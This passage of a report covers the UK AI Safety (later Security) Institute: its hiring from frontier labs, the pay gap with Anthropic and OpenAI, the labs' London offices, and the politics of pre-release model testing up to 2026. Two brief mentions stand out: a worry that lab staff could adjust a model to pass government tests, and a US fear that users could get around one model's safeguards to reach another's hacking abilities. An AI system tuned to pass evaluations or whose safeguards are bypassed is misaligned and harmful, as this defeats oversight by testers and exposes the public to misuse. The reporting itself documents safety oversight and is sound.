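The emphasis on building models has caused some disagreement. In November 2026 Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab became part of Microsoft AI. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who had helped to organise research at Microsoft, said the division favoured making models larger over the research he wanted to pursue, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities*. Microsoft Research replied that the lab would continue its work. Langford disagreed with the division's priorities and was not discussing London, but his account matches the jobs Suleyman listed for the hub in 2024.

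Suleyman has continued to speak about safety. In September 2026 he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the leading labs to coordinate, including by disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. This would be a substantial commitment if companies adopted it, but it concerns how labs should behave towards outsiders and gives little information about what Microsoft's London researchers do.

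The hub's original home, Microsoft's main London office in Paddington, is due to close. In December 2026 Microsoft announced that it would move the office in 2028 to Belgrove House, a nine-floor building opposite King's Cross station. The new office will house engineering, corporate and sales staff, according to *Microsoft to take over major King's Cross building* (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft will keep its offices in Soho and Farringdon, so the AI team could go to any of the three. Darren Hardman, who runs Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, said the company wanted to be closer to customers, partners and "the next generation of talent". The King's Cross office will also be close to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the researchers all four companies want to hire.

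## The AI Safety Institute and the labs: staff, pay and access to models

The British government wanted to hire the same researchers. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, only one of the about 1,500 civil servants in the government's science and technology department was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. The Taskforce published these numbers in its first progress report that September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

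Hogarth wanted government researchers to test frontier models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The work required people who understood how companies build such models, and many of them worked for those companies.

On 26 October Sunak announced that a new AI Safety Institute (AISI) would continue the Taskforce's work over the longer term, and he launched it at the Bletchley summit a week later. By then Britain had agreed to work with the new US AI Safety Institute and to collaborate with Singapore on testing, according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI had a more secure future than the Taskforce, but it still had to recruit from the same small group.

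### Hiring from the labs

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report, just before the summit, that persuading leading researchers to join the government was "the hardest challenge we have faced". Companies offered more money, more prestige and better chances to learn.

Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June 2023 to 50 by early September, 150 by the end of October and 168 by January. It is a poor guide to the size of the team, since one veteran can count for as much as five newcomers. In February 2024, Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that he had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May he had just over 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

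Two of the most senior recruits came from frontier labs. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on AGI governance, joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on making very capable AI systems behave as people intend. He became a research director and later chief scientist. The early team also included researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft.

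Hogarth recruited from universities too. Yarin Gal became a research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took charge of research on AI's effects on society. David Krueger of Cambridge helped set up the team and went back to academic work after six months.

### The pay gap

Anthropic's British company employed an average of 43 people in 2024 and spent about £24 million on them, or roughly £560,000 each. City AM reported a breakdown of this spending from the company's accounts.

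| Anthropic's UK staff costs, 2024 | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | £12.3 million | £286,000 |
| Share awards | £9.6 million | £223,000 |
| Social security | £1.6 million | £37,000 |
| Pensions | £0.4 million | £9,000 |
| All staff costs | £24 million | £558,000 |

City AM rounded the totals, so the averages could be a few thousand pounds out.

The AI Safety Institute's top advertised salary for technical staff in 2024 was £135,000. Civil service pay scales are much lower, so the institute added an allowance to the base salary. A job advertised in April 2024 paid £105,000 to £135,000, made up of a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) offered £65,000 to £135,000, also made up of a base salary and an allowance, for a fixed term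 of 18 to 24 months.

Anthropic's average salary was therefore more than twice AISI's advertised maximum, and nearly four times that maximum with share awards included. The £558,000 figure is less suitable for comparison because it includes social security and pension payments, which AISI also had to make on top of salaries.

A few highly paid employees can distort the average in a company this small. If three of the 43 employees had cost £3 million each, for example, the other 40 would have averaged £375,000, a third less than the overall figure but still far more than AISI paid. The accounts do not give a median. They also combine researchers with sales and business staff, so a researcher's typical pay could be higher or lower than the average. The value of share awards is also uncertain, because accountants estimate it and employees of a private company cannot always sell their shares.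 But the comparison is between Anthropic's average and AISI's maximum, so it probably understates the gap between typical employees.

The gap has since widened. OpenAI's British staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, according to the accounts that Ingham reported, though share awards made up much of this. By May 2026 AISI's pay limit for everyone except senior leaders had risen by only £10,000, to £145,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 and a pension contribution of £66,631, and asked for a substantial record of research in frontier AI.

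### What AISI offered instead

Hogarth's team accepted that it could not compete on pay, so it decided to "compete on mission". This worked with at least some people. Leung took "a big pay cut" to leave OpenAI, according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung* (2024). The Star reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages for what some of them called a government "tour of duty".

Irving argued that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies to coordinate. Very few senior researchers did technical work of that kind, so he expected to have more influence at AISI than in a lab. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety work inside a lab "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the benefits often justified the risk, but the trade-off had made him uneasy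 in his old job.

AISI could also offer computing power, though not on the labs' scale. The Taskforce had helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with thousands of advanced chips, to narrow what it called the "compute divide" between companies and public researchers. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now promises "ample compute", freedom from product pressure and pre-release access to several frontier models. Losing access to the models would therefore hurt AISI's recruitment as well as its testing.

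### Leaving AISI

Documented moves from AISI to frontier labs are harder to find than moves the other way. UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) that Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start an alignment research non-profit. When he left DeepMind, he had assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. He called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), because safety teams at AI companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and outsiders can try others.

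Junior researchers may have moved to labs without attracting attention. AISI hires people on short contracts, and two years of testing unreleased models would be useful experience for a job at a lab.

The best-known moves from government to a lab involve political influence more than research. Anthropic recruited Sunak and later Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, as openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* pointed out. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic before he joined the government, and he took steps to avoid a conflict of interest when he joined, according to The Star.

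### Did the new offices help or hurt?

More labs in London could have helped AISI recruit. Researchers are more willing to move to a city with several possible employers, and someone who joins the government for two years risks less if OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind are all hiring nearby afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic arrived in London too late, and with too few people, to explain AISI's early success. AISI's team took shape in 2023, when both labs had only small teams in Britain. Google DeepMind and the universities were much larger local sources of talent. Leung came from OpenAI, but she joined for the government's mission, and there is no sign that OpenAI's London office influenced her move.

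Hogarth also looked for staff in San Francisco, the companies' home city. In May 2024 AISI said it would open an office there to work closely with the American government and "tap global talent". The decision suggests that the London cluster did not meet AISI's needs, even though American labs were expanding there to find researchers. It is unclear how long the San Francisco office lasted or how many people worked there. AISI's current recruitment page lists London and six other places in Britain, but not San Francisco.

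The evidence that American companies made hiring harder is strongest for start-ups. In The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* (2026), Dan Hyde, who runs the executive-search firm Erevena, warned of pressure on local companies. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024. Leases are a rough guide to future hiring, but a company that leases an office for 800 people presumably plans to fill it.

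Anthropic hired Humanloop's team in August 2025 without buying the company or its intellectual property. Humanloop began as a spin-out from University College London and had raised money from venture capital funds, including Index Ventures, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. The researchers kept working on AI with far more resources, but Britain lost an independent company, and any start-up or public body that might have hired them lost the chance.

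One recruiter's warning and one team's departure do not show how much pay has risen across London. The evidence of harm to universities is even weaker. The labs' salaries must tempt some academics, but AISI also recruited from Oxford and Cambridge, and Gal's arrangement shows that a professor can work for AISI and keep a university post.

How much the new London offices affected AISI's recruitment probably depended on the recruit. Labs were already hiring internationally, so a top researcher willing to move to California could earn a lab salary whether or not Anthropic had a London office. The offices mattered more to people who wanted to stay in Britain. Before 2023 they could work for Google DeepMind or earn much less elsewhere, but by 2026 they had several well-paid alternatives to a government job.

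### From a promise to the first tests

AISI also depended on the labs for the models it tested. Sunak had obtained a promise of pre-release access at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He announced it at London Tech Week as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share, and warned that they could use the relationship to influence safety policy.

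British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights, including a thief, can run and study the model without the company's help. The labs refused. Officials then realised they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request, which they privately admitted had been a mistake.

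Testing on a company's own computers was also a problem, because employees could watch and perhaps adjust the model to pass. TIME reported a compromise in which the labs would not log AISI's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information.

In September 2023 the Taskforce wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure it. By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before release. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The government contributed to the delay, along with reluctant companies, by asking for access before it had decided how to use it.

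In May 2024 AISI could cite one completed pre-release test of a frontier model. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that AISI had tested 16 models by November, and that officials said the labs had come forward because it was "world leading". TIME confirmed that at least three of the 16 were tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. All three labs that made the 2023 promise had therefore given AISI real access, but AISI may have tested most of the 16 models only after their public release.

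AISI's access to models did not give it power over their release. It often kept its results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. Irving told TIME that the tests could identify dangers but could not show that a model was safe, and that some experiments were possible only inside the labs. He also acknowledged that AISI had to preserve good relations with companies in "a purely voluntary regime".

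### Security and growth, 2025

The Labour government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned that this could leave many harms unaddressed. Irving's account of his time at AISI describes continuing research on both loss of control and alignment, which contradicts the view in Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that the institute no longer appeared concerned with AI escaping human control.

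On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI (2025), the memorandum's non-binding commitments covered public services, data centres and a new programme for sharing technical information, which would extend the company's work with AISI. OpenAI also confirmed that it planned to expand in Britain.

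AISI stood to learn more about what OpenAI's models could do. But OpenAI did not promise to submit every new model before release, and the government was now negotiating over safety, jobs and its own use of the company's products all at once. A minister who wants all three has less freedom to complain if a company is slow to deliver one.

### Whether a London office made a difference

Google DeepMind is based in London, so it offers the best test of whether having a lab nearby secures AISI access to its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving AISI access beforehand, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). The company said it had shared the model with AISI, but did not dispute that it did so after release. Anthropic, by contrast, had submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to AISI before release in 2024, when its British workforce was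 still small.

AISI and the labs also had little practical need to be near each other, because AISI could test a model over the internet. Personal contacts probably helped, but the important ones were not necessarily in London. After visiting the Bay Area in 2023, Hogarth thanked people there who had been "spending their goodwill with company leaders" to promote the Taskforce. London offices may have made meetings easier and given former colleagues more chances to talk, but it is hard to find a model that AISI tested because of those offices.

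### Washington intervenes, 2026

By 2026 the US government, as well as the companies, was deciding what Britain could test. In June the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and reach Mythos 5's more powerful hacking abilities, which Anthropic disputed. Starmer asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

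In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the stated reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Both companies had more than doubled their London workforces since 2024, but this gave Britain no protection against a request from the US government.

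The White House reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that testing would continue. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".
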